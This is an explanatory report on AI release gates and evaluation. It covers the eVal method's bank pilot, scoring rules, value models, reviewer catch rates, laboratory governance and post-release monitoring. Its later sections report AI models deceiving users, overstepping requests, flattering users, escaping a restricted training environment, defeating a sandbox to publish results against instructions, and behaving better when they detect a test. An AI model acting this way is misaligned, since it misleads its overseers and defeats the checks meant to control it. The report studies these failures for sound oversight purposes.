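Ali and colleagues tried eVal on three workflows at a large bank, but only one produced graded quality results. In that workflow, software drafts a section of a credit memo, a document analysts write when a company wants to borrow. A second step checks the draft against the bank's credit policy. People graded drafts from two models, and the table shows three of the six measures that counted towards the gate.

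| Measure | Minimum | Target | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences | under 10% | under 5% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Citations that the text reflected | over 65% | over 70% | 88% | 76% |
| Policy breaches that the check flagged | over 75% | over 80% | 80% | 95% |

Based on the measured rates alone, the gate would release Llama and restrict Gemini, because a rate of 80% does not exceed the 80% threshold. Ali and colleagues point out that this distinction is meaningless without a confidence interval, and the bank had not recorded its sample sizes.

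We can still calculate how large the samples had to be. Gemini's 80% would clear even the 75% minimum only if graders had checked about 290 policy items. With 100 items, the interval would run from 71% to 87%, and the system would be held. To clear the 5% target, Llama's 3.2% would need about 560 sentences and Gemini's 1.6% would need about 160. The samples would actually have to be larger than this, because sentences in the same memo tend to share mistakes.

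The bank also compared the models with a single score, which eVal calls the Efficacy Index. It rescales each measure so that 0 is the minimum threshold and 1 is the target, caps the result at 3, and takes a weighted average. With equal weights, Llama led Gemini 2.59 to 2.45. Ali and colleagues report that Gemini led 2.62 to 2.37 when unsupported sentences and citations were given more weight.

That reversal is uncertain because the weights printed in the paper add up to 1.15 instead of 1. Used as printed, they give Gemini 2.75 and Llama 2.76. If the four smaller weights are reduced to bring the total to 1, Gemini leads by 2.38 to 2.31. The models were close, and which one came first depended on whether the bank cared more about unsupported sentences or missed policy breaches. Ali and colleagues recommend fixing the weights before anyone sees the results, since a manager could otherwise choose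 weights that favour a particular model.

The bank recorded the thresholds for irrelevant sentences the wrong way round, with the target looser than the minimum, which would also have distorted the index. Both models were comfortably within both limits, but with the thresholds as recorded, the formula gives them −1, the worst possible score. The published scores can be reproduced only by swapping the two thresholds. A company can prevent this error with one line of code that rejects any target looser than its minimum.

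The pilot is decent evidence that staff in a regulated business can use the method, since three departments defined tasks, measures and reference answers. It is much weaker evidence on whether using the gate leads to good decisions. The testers did not repeat runs, some graders knew which system had written each output, and the two models may have run with different settings. Nobody checked whether the approved drafts caused problems later.

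### Must every measure pass?

eVal's gate requires every measure to pass because one harm does not cancel another. Suppose the retailer's assistant got 95% of amounts right, one point below the minimum, and handled 95% of disputes without an unnecessary referral, five points above the target. On eVal's scale the two scores are −0.5 and 2, and their average is 0.75, most of the way to the target. The assistant would be making more mistakes than the clerks it replaced, and the average would hide this behind its speed.

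Ali and colleagues also offer a version of the index that averages logarithms, which penalises weak measures more heavily. This assistant scores 0.22 on that version, which is lower but still above zero, so it would pass even under the stricter average.

An all-must-pass rule fails sound systems more often as the number of measures grows, so eVal applies it only to measures tied to a material harm. The rule can also hold back a system that is excellent in most respects because of a trivial shortfall in one.

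Ali and colleagues predict that a company using their rule will have to reverse fewer approvals, and will restrict more releases, than one using any weighted average. They have not tested this. A company with a few years of records could do so by applying both rules to its past releases and counting how many approvals under each went wrong.

Until someone does, it is sensible to use the all-must-pass rule to decide whether a system passes, and a weighted average to choose among those that do. Averages are also fine within a single measure. For example, the retailer can grade explanations of price, quantity and discount disputes separately and combine the results into one error rate, provided a mistake in any of the three does about the same damage.

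### How many firms let the results decide

Some companies let a system that passes automated evaluations go live without human review. VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed 140 people in August 2026 (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Among those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% either allowed some changes to go live on automated results alone or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

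The August respondents included more people with the final say on buying AI, but trust also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. Still, each month's respondents were a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The groups also seem to have differed in ways the survey did not capture, since use of OpenAI's evaluation tools apparently jumped from 31% to 59% in the same month, and companies rarely adopt software that fast. The drop in trust may be real, but two surveys like these are weak evidence of a trend.

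The August figures are more useful on their own. Of the organisations with agents, 32% already let specific low-risk agents or changes through without review, and another 24% were working towards it.

Respondents also had reason to be careful. Among those whose organisations test before release, 61% reported at least one case in the past year in which an agent or AI feature passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. The failure rate per release could be much lower. If each release had a 3% chance of causing such a failure, a company making 30 releases a year would have about a 60% chance of at least one. The survey does not show how often systems that pass tests later fail, but a company can calculate its own rate by recording every release and every later failure.

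### Reviews at the laboratories

OpenAI makes release decisions in stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers research, employee use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move between stages, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees then use it with access to the internet and company systems. Before public release, the company runs further safety tests, examines the alerts from internal use and has outsiders test its most capable models. Internal use gives reviewers evidence from real work, which no test set fully reproduces. It also exposes the company to risks from the model, so the review before internal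 use matters as much as the one before public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also applies to some internal uses, where a model might get around human oversight.

Two OpenAI decisions in September 2026 show the difference between restricting a system and holding it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI planned to release it with stronger safeguards. Later that month, the company cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After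 It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Safeguards can contain a dangerous ability by limiting who uses it and for what. They are less effective against a model that misleads its users, because it deceives the people who are supposed to notice the problem.

In September, OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for better answers) continues, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Ideally, these documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument about risk backed by evidence. OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

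The same kind of argument could support a release decision, but it needs more than passing scores. For the retailer's assistant, the claim might be that no customer will see another customer's prices. The argument would be that the database blocks such requests whatever the model does, and the evidence would include the attack results and a test of the database permissions. A reviewer can then challenge the reasoning, for example by pointing out that the assistant also reads shared email folders.

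Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The details may change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules, but the advisory group was still at work in November.

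Microsoft leaves most assessments to product teams and sends only sensitive cases to central reviewers. That suits a company with thousands of cases, but if a product team misjudges its own system, the central reviewers may never see it.

Other developers have made similar promises in writing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists features that developers' policies share, including conditions for halting development, timetables for testing, and internal and external oversight. These are statements of intent, and a developer can adopt all of them without ever having stopped a release.

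### When good numbers outweighed testers' doubts

The best-documented bad release decision at an AI laboratory is OpenAI's release of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update came to be released.

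The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests on the update, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on real traffic, and the small number of users who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it.

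OpenAI then had to choose between the measurements and the testers' impressions, and it decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began returning to the old version, which took about a day.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The update would probably have passed eVal's all-must-pass rule too, since that rule covers only what someone has chosen to measure.

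OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. Until then, its blocking safety tests had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and it had used measurements of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give feedback. Seventeen months later, the decision to hold GPT-6.1 Astra over deception was consistent with the new policy, though this does not prove that the policy caused it.

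Giving every tester a veto would block too many sound releases. If ten testers each independently object to 10% of sound releases, about 65% of those releases will draw at least one objection. At the retailer, a written objection instead pauses the release until someone has turned the objection into a test. For GPT-4o, a tester could have written a few dozen conversations in which the user is plainly wrong, then compared how often the old and new versions agreed with the user. That takes a day or two and would have replaced the vague feeling with a measurement.

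### Who signs, and who may overrule

In eVal, results go on a scorecard with no optional fields, so the people who sign it cannot later claim they weren't told about a limitation such as a sample of 50. The scorecard names the business owner, the model owner and a reviewer from the independent risk department. It also lists the exact configuration, every measure with its interval and sample size, any flag for too few runs, the conditions of use and the date of the next review.

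eVal does not say who may approve what once the results are in. The retailer settles this by risk tier.

| Risk tier | All targets met | Restricted release | Exception to a missed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Automatic release | System owner | Risk department |
| Middle | System owner | System owner and risk department | Chief risk officer |
| High | System owner and risk department | Chief risk officer | Chief executive, who informs the board |

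Automatic release in the low tier spares managers from reviewing routine changes to 80 systems. About a third of the agent-deploying organisations in VentureBeat's survey had adopted this practice for low-risk cases. At the retailer, a person still checks a random 5% of automatic releases for systems that no longer belong in the low tier.

Stopping a release is easier than forcing one through. Any signer can hold a system, and nobody whose bonus or deadline depends on the launch can approve an exception. The retailer's managers face the same pressure to launch quickly as Meta's managers do. Because needless holds also do harm, a team that thinks a hold is mistaken can appeal to the next level up, which must reply within five working days.

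The person who overrules the gate writes down the reason, the risk they accepted and the evidence they relied on. If OpenAI's staff had written "we are launching because users like it" next to "testers say it feels off", someone might have asked whether users' liking it was the right measure.

Some failures do not qualify for an exception. For example, no one at the retailer can sign one for an assistant that revealed another customer's prices in a test. The team has to fix the fault or add a control, then rerun the tests.

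### How exceptions expire

Temporary exceptions tend to last because removing one takes work and leaving it in place has no downside for its owner. The retailer therefore gives every exception an owner, an extra control, an expiry date no more than 30 days away, and a test result that would end it early.

The deployment software enforces the date. If the assistant has not met its minimum threshold by then, the software restores the last approved version or, if there isn't one, sends disputes to employees. An email reminder would be simpler to set up, but people could ignore it far more easily. The team has to rehearse the switch beforehand, because OpenAI needed about a day to return safely to a version of GPT-4o it had run the week before.

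An owner can renew an exception once, with approval from one level higher than before. After that, the company has to either relax the minimum or stop using the assistant. If the assistant has run for two months at 95% accuracy and the managers are content, perhaps the minimum was too strict, and the people who set it should change it openly and give a reason.

Emergencies need a faster route. A provider may withdraw a model at short notice, or an engineer may find a security hole that could do more harm than a rushed fix. The retailer then runs the zero-limit tests and 100 ordinary cases, releases the fix for 72 hours and completes the full test within that time. The central group counts these releases by team, because a team with an emergency every month is probably avoiding the release gate.

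### Signs of a gate that no longer constrains anyone

A release gate can keep producing scorecards and signatures long after it has stopped affecting decisions. There is little research on how to recognise this in AI testing, but a company can look for several signs in its own records.

**The gate never stops a version.** If 5% of versions should be held, a working gate would pass 60 in a row less than 5% of the time. A long run of passes can happen even when the gate works, because good engineers run the tests themselves and fix the faults before they submit a version. The retailer checks its logs for those earlier failures.

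**Standards change after the results arrive.** Relaxing one threshold may be justified, but if most changes come in the week after a failed test and nearly all of them loosen the rule, the company is setting its thresholds to fit the results. Moving a system to a lower risk tier also loosens the standard it has to meet, so the retailer lists those changes next to its exceptions.

**The reasons all look alike.** Identical wording, as in the US Department of Justice's AI inventory, can be accurate, but it usually means nobody considered the cases one by one. Very short approval times are another clue, since a manager who signs a twelve-page scorecard 40 seconds after opening it has not read it.

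The retailer compares how often customers see failures from systems that met every target and from systems released under an exception. If the rates are the same, the release gate may be measuring the wrong things, or the extra controls on the exceptions may be working. Someone has to read the individual cases to tell which.

The most direct way to check the release process is to submit a version that should fail. Twice a year, the retailer's central group takes a working assistant, removes the instruction to consult the delivery record and submits it through the normal process under an ordinary version number. The group tells only the chief risk officer, and the deployment software keeps that version from reaching customers whatever the signers decide. If the signers approve it, the group traces which test missed the fault or who approved the version despite it.

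## Weighing expected losses against the cost of delay

While the invoice-dispute assistant waits at the release gate for more tests, the hypothetical retailer's clerks keep settling disputes by hand. The value of the labour the assistant would have saved is the opportunity cost of waiting, meaning the value a company gives up by not taking the best alternative. Releasing early has an expected loss from the errors that reach customers. To compare the two, the retailer has to put both in dollars.

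### eVal's value model

eVal includes a formula for this. Ali and colleagues start with the value of the staff time a system saves, then add better outcomes and avoided losses. They subtract the cost of running the system, connecting it to other software and redoing failed work. Last, they subtract the errors that reviewers miss, multiplied by the cost of each. Without the smaller terms, the printed formula is:

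Annual value = N × c × (manual time − review time) − N × c × review time − N × π × ℓ

N is the number of tasks per year and c is the hourly cost of staff. π is the probability that an error gets past the reviewer, estimated as the hallucination rate × (1 − reviewer catch rate), and ℓ is the cost of that error.

Estimates of the time a model saves have to subtract review time, which can be most of the time a task still takes. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a test made of professional tasks, it claimed that models were roughly 100 times faster than experts. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) points out that GDPval's experts needed 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If someone reviews every output, the work can go at most 3.7 times as fast, even with a model that answers instantly.

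The printed formula subtracts review time twice, once inside the brackets and once after them, so the second review term should be removed. A dispute takes the retailer's clerks 20 minutes by hand and 5 minutes with the assistant and a reviewer. At $80 an hour, the 15 minutes saved are worth $20. The printed formula would subtract another $6.67 for the same 5 minutes, which would understate the assistant's value by $667,000 over 100,000 disputes a year.

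The other fault makes a system look better than it is. The hallucination rate is a share of sentences, while N counts whole tasks. In the bank pilot, 3.2% of the sentences Llama 4 wrote were unsupported. If such errors are independent, a 20-sentence section has a 48% chance of containing at least one, yet the formula would use 3.2%. Errors tend to cluster in the same documents, so the true share is probably lower than 48%, but it can't be calculated from the sentence rate, so a company has to count the tasks that contain a costly error.

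The retailer can do this from its latest test, in which the assistant proposed 12 wrong amounts in 630 disputes. Two were wrong by only a few cents, which leaves ten costly errors, or 1.6% of disputes.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Ali and colleagues call the reviewer catch rate the least-studied quantity in the literature. They suspect it is below 70% for fluent drafts with citations and falls as drafts get better, but they have not tested either guess.

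To measure how reliably reviewers correct errors, testers plant known errors in a sample of outputs, mix these with untouched ones and count how many errors the reviewers correct. Reviewers should not know which outputs contain errors, or how many do. An error counts as corrected only if the reviewer replaces it with the right answer, because a wrong correction still leaves the output wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-assistance programme, shows that this step matters. With AI-guided review alone, 21 jurisdictions met the error target when people successfully corrected all the real errors that AI had flagged, and 17 met it when people corrected 60% of them.

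Measured catch rates for human reviewers vary widely. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors Biro and colleagues planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of 88%. Speech-recognition mistakes may be easier to notice because a misheard word often makes no sense in context, while a wrong amount in a well-written explanation looks as plausible as a correct one.

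The catch rate also depends on which errors the testers plant. The evidence here comes from AI reviewers, which are cheaper to study than people. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers, and one reviewer based on GPT-5.5 caught 22% of one type and 80% of another. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of altering it. The retailer's planted errors therefore include missing discounts and ignored delivery records as well as wrong digits.

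Trust can lower the catch rate without anyone changing the review procedure. Lijo had an AI reviewer check nine figures in each of 40 business briefs, 30% of which contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no errors got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Instructing it to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped. The experiment used one model and isn't direct evidence about people, but people have the same reason to relax when a system has a good record. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an appeal in which invented legal citations had got past both the lawyer who filed them and the trial court, which relied on them in its order.

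The retailer plants 40 errors among 800 closed disputes and asks its reviewers to check every amount against the delivery record, as they will after release. They correct 28 of the 40, a catch rate of 70%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 55% to 82%.

### What two weeks' delay costs

The table assumes that the assistant handles all 100,000 disputes a year, ignoring the temporary $1,000 limit on its release. Each uncaught error costs an assumed $500, which covers staff time, the refund and the occasional lost customer.

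| | Catch rate 70% | Catch rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved, net of review | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Costly errors (1.6% of disputes) | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Errors that reach customers | 480 | 960 |
| Loss at $500 each | $240,000 | $480,000 |
| Annual value | $1,760,000 | $1,520,000 |
| Value lost in two weeks' delay | $68,000 | $58,000 |

Model fees of about 20 cents a dispute would take off another $20,000 a year, too little to affect the decision. Money already spent building the assistant doesn't belong in the table either, because the retailer cannot get it back by waiting.

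If managers disagree about the $500, they can calculate how much an uncaught error would have to cost before the assistant stopped saving money. Lijo calls this the break-even defect cost. The assistant saves $20 per dispute and lets an error through in 0.48% of them, so it saves money overall as long as an uncaught error costs less than $20 / 0.0048, or about $4,200. Lijo applied the same idea to a well-known experiment with management consultants, on a task chosen because GPT-4 did it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 finished about 7 to 12 minutes sooner but were wrong more often. GPT-4 was worth using only if correcting a wrong answer later took less than about 48 minutes.

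On the table's figures, the retailer would gain $107,000 a year by dropping review. Reviewing each of the 100,000 disputes for five minutes costs $667,000 a year, and at a 70% catch rate it prevents 1,120 errors that would have cost $560,000.

The retailer's error rate is too uncertain to support that conclusion. Review pays for itself if more than 1.9% of disputes contain a costly error, and ten errors in 630 disputes are compatible with a true rate as high as 2.9%. Lijo suggests that anyone who wants to skip review should first collect enough consecutive clean audits, about three divided by the break-even error rate, or about 160 for the retailer. An assistant that errs 1.6% of the time has only an 8% chance of passing that many in a row.

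### When another test is worth the wait

The retailer tested the assistant on closed disputes, but new ones may be different. Suppose several large customers have just moved to a contract with unfamiliar discount rules, and the finance team thinks there is a 10% chance that the true error rate is 16%. At that error rate and a 70% catch rate, 4,800 errors a year would reach customers and cost $2.4 million, which would make the assistant's annual value −$0.4 million.

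A further test could settle the matter. The assistant would process two weeks of new disputes without sending anything to customers, and experts would work out the correct amount in 750 of them. At half an hour per dispute, the experts' time would cost $30,000.

The value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve if the company runs a test first. It can't exceed the value of perfect information, which would come from a test that is always right. If the retailer releases the assistant now, its expected annual value is 0.9 × $1.76 million − 0.1 × $0.4 million, or $1.544 million. If the retailer knew the truth, it would release the assistant in the good case and withhold it in the bad one, which raises the expected value to $1.584 million. Perfect information is therefore worth the difference, $40,000.

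The test is worth at most $40,000, but its expected cost is about $91,000. That is the $30,000 plus about $61,000 for the 90% chance that the assistant is sound and the delay wastes $68,000. The retailer should therefore release now.

Now suppose that the bad case also brings a $10 million legal loss, because the overcharged customers sue together.

| | Without the legal loss | With the legal loss |
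|---|---|---|
| Annual value in the bad case | −$0.4 million | −$10.4 million |
| Expected value of releasing now | $1.544 million | $0.544 million |
| Expected value with perfect information | $1.584 million | $1.584 million |
| Value of perfect information | $40,000 | $1,040,000 |
| Expected cost of the test and the delay | $91,000 | $91,000 |

The test is now clearly worth running, although the probabilities, the price and the length of the delay have not changed. Releasing today would still make money on average, but that is not enough reason to do it, because testing first has a much higher expected value.

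### Imperfect tests and early rollback

No real test is perfect, so suppose this one detects a bad assistant 80% of the time and raises a false alarm about a good one 10% of the time, and that each false alarm adds another two weeks of delay. With the $10 million at stake, catching 80% of bad cases is worth $832,000. The false alarms cost about $6,000 on average. After subtracting that and the $91,000 cost of the test and the first delay, the retailer is still $735,000 better off. The gain falls to $589,000 if managers abandon the assistant after a false alarm instead of investigating.

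When the possible loss is this large, even a poor test can be worth running, since one that caught only a tenth of bad cases would roughly cover its cost. Without the legal loss, an imperfect test is worth even less than the perfect one the retailer has already rejected.

Testing is less valuable when the company can learn from real use and roll back early. If the retailer could detect a 16% error rate within four weeks and withdraw the assistant, the bad case would cost $31,000 instead of $400,000, and knowing about it beforehand would be worth only $3,000.

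For the legal loss, the answer depends on when the harm happens. If damages grow with the number of overcharged customers, four weeks would cost $800,000 in the bad case. Preventing a 10% chance of that is worth $80,000, slightly less than the test costs, so the retailer should release the assistant and watch it closely. If the first few wrong bills trigger the whole $10 million claim, withdrawing the assistant after four weeks saves almost nothing, so the retailer should test first. It should also test first if the risk is a leak of customers' prices, because switching off the software can't undo a leak.

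### Where the method can mislead

The 10% chance of a bad assistant is the finance team's guess. Sometimes the exact figure matters little, because managers can calculate the probability at which the decision changes. With the $10 million loss, the test is worth running if the chance of a bad assistant is above about 0.9%. A team that puts the chance between 5% and 20% can decide to run the test without agreeing on a figure. If its guesses run from 0.1% to 5%, the calculation doesn't settle the decision, because the team doesn't know whether the chance is above 0.9%.

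Expected losses are harder to estimate for rare, severe harms. Multiplying a failure rate by the volume of use, as Broadwater does, works well when testers have seen enough failures to estimate the rate. The retailer has seen no disclosures of another customer's prices. Even 3,000 clean runs would be compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000, or 100 disclosures in 100,000 disputes. At an assumed $50,000 per disclosure, the expected loss would be $5 million a year, but it would be only $5,000 if the true rate were one in a million. Because the same test results fit both rates, the calculation doesn't help managers. Broadwater also warns that failures may not be independent, in which case the real uncertainty is greater than the calculated uncertainty.

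Expected cost also doesn't show whether a company could survive the loss. A 10% chance of losing $10 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1 million, but losing $10 million might bankrupt a small firm that could survive losing $1 million.

The retailer counts customers' losses in full, whether or not they complain. If its value model included only the company's own costs, it would count unnoticed overcharges as income. For example, if the assistant bills a customer $1,840 instead of $1,480 and the customer never notices, the retailer's accounts show a gain of $360. The retailer has no good way to set a price on some harms, such as a ranking tool wrongly rejecting a job applicant.

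The calculation so far leaves out the clerks' mistakes, which belong under eVal's "losses avoided". The clerks get 4% of amounts wrong. If those mistakes also cost $500 each, replacing the clerks saves another $2 million a year. This raises the assistant's value to $3.76 million and the cost of a two-week delay to $145,000. Even if the assistant had a 16% error rate, it would be worth $1.6 million, so without the legal loss the extra test could not change the decision.

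The clerks' mistakes arguably belong in the calculation, since a fair comparison needs both sides. They could also be priced much lower, since some were only a few cents and the finance team has never traced what they cost. A manager who wants to launch will tend to find the first argument convincing, so the retailer has the four people who sign the thresholds agree on these inputs before the test. Ali and colleagues recommend entering each input as a range and reporting the value as an interval. A year later, the retailer compares the estimates with what happened, because a team that has always overestimated savings will probably do so again.

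### Setting safety limits before comparing money

One way to address these problems is to set limits on harm first, then compare options financially only if they meet those limits. eVal does this by applying its release gate before its value model. OpenAI similarly called for safety documents before frontier training continues, with no exception for expensive delays.

The retailer can release the assistant without review, release it with review, or wait. Releasing without review has the highest estimated value, at $1.87 million a year. But the managers had already decided to allow wrong amounts to reach customers in at most 2% of disputes. The pessimistic estimate without review is 2.9%, so the retailer rules out that option regardless of its value. With review, the pessimistic estimate is about 1.3%, even if reviewers catch only 55% of errors. The retailer then chooses between releasing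 with review and waiting by comparing their estimated financial value.

A limit of 2% is still a trade-off, since it accepts some harm in return for some benefit. The advantage is that people make the trade once, in the open, before they know which product it will block. A limit can also be too strict, and then customers wait longer for refunds they are owed. It is still worth calculating the benefits lost by rejecting options that fail a limit, so that managers know how much they would gain by improving the system or, if the limit was a mistake, by changing it openly.

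### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI accepted two costly delays in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold for longer. The delays followed a security incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

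The second pause began after a research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September. The model had found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot through it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until it could check its fixes and attack them again. The company would not resume training the escaped model and planned a new run instead.

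OpenAI put no dollar figure on either delay. In August it wrote only that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave a number only for monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that the company will not bill customers for the monitoring.

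Multiplying the number of idle chips by their rental price doesn't give an outsider a good estimate of what the August pause cost. The pause covered only some training, and smaller runs continued. The chips may also have had other uses. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing capacity. If it could use idle training chips to serve customers, the pause cost less than it appeared to. The discarded training run raises the estimate, as does any business lost to rivals.

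That last cost depends on what competitors do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with rival laboratories, which would reduce the cost of waiting for each of them. In August, Anthropic saw no need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its safeguards already prevent the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. Anthropic may have faced a smaller expected loss than OpenAI, or it may have judged delay more costly. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they have no figures from either company.

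The pauses show that a company under heavy commercial pressure can decide that waiting is worth it, but they are not evidence that OpenAI made a calculation like the retailer's or that two weeks was the right length.

### Launches, purchases and insurance

Test results have changed how laboratories launch models. They led OpenAI, for example, to strengthen Astra's safeguards. Axios reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models to selected partners first. A limited release reduces the opportunity cost of delay because some customers benefit while the company gathers evidence.

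Tests can also change what a company buys. In its comparison, Verint found that two replacement models could not keep to its format. Lijo tested a choice that many buyers face, between a cheap model reviewed by a stronger one and the stronger model alone. Neither let an error through in 20 sets of company accounts, but the pair cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. The single model is the better choice for that task, though 20 sets are too few to rule out rare mistakes.

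The retailer's catch rate also affects whether a better model is worth buying. Suppose a vendor offers one that halves the assistant's error rate to 0.8% for an extra 80 cents per dispute, or $80,000 a year. With reviewers catching 70% of errors, the better model prevents $120,000 of losses, more than it costs. If they caught 90%, it would prevent only $40,000, less than it costs.

Public examples of a test result changing an insurance price are much harder to find, but the arithmetic is simple. An insurer covering a 10% chance of a $10 million claim has to charge more than $1 million. If the assistant then passes the imperfect test described above, which detects 80% of bad assistants and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, the chance that it is bad falls to 2.4% and the expected claim falls to about $240,000. A $30,000 test could therefore be worth far more to the retailer for negotiating its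 premium than for checking its own decision.

The insurer would need good reasons to believe the result, because a retailer could repeat the test in private until the assistant passed and submit only the last score. The insurer would want an independent tester, the full record of attempts and the exact configuration tested. It would also want to know when the retailer changes the model, since the lower premium is based on a test of the old one.

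## Monitoring, runtime controls and retesting after release

The hypothetical retailer releases its invoice-dispute assistant with an employee reviewing every amount. The assistant passed tests that used one model, closed disputes and last year's contracts, but the model, disputes and contracts can all be different once customers use it. In VentureBeat's survey, 61% of the organisations that test before release had seen a system pass its tests and then fail when customers used it.

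### Why a system that passed can still fail

Users do things that testers don't think of. The Claude Code bug that deleted the assistant's earlier reasoning affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because an unrelated display change hid the bug in most of the sessions its staff tried.

A system's data changes too. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), a report on a panel of engineers, lists "embedding drift" among the problems that can lead to significant errors. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and search tools compare embeddings to find relevant passages. If the retailer updates the software that calculates embeddings but keeps the old embeddings, the assistant may retrieve the wrong contract while every part still appears to work.

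Vendors also change settings. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks. Users complained, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic knew from its tests that quality would drop, but it misjudged how much users would mind.

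Long interactions give a system more chances to go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for long periods. In an internal evaluation, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the benchmark's instructions told participants to publish on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (an isolated environment meant to block outside access), then published the results. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, so a three-message test is weak evidence of how the retailer's assistant will behave by the fortieth message.

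### When a model recognises the test

A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of testing can pass every test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models before release, describes this work in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

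OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, although a model can consider that it might be in a test without letting that affect its behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape one of the model's choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the choices changed, or by how much.

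In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured the change in a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. The task had a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one task.

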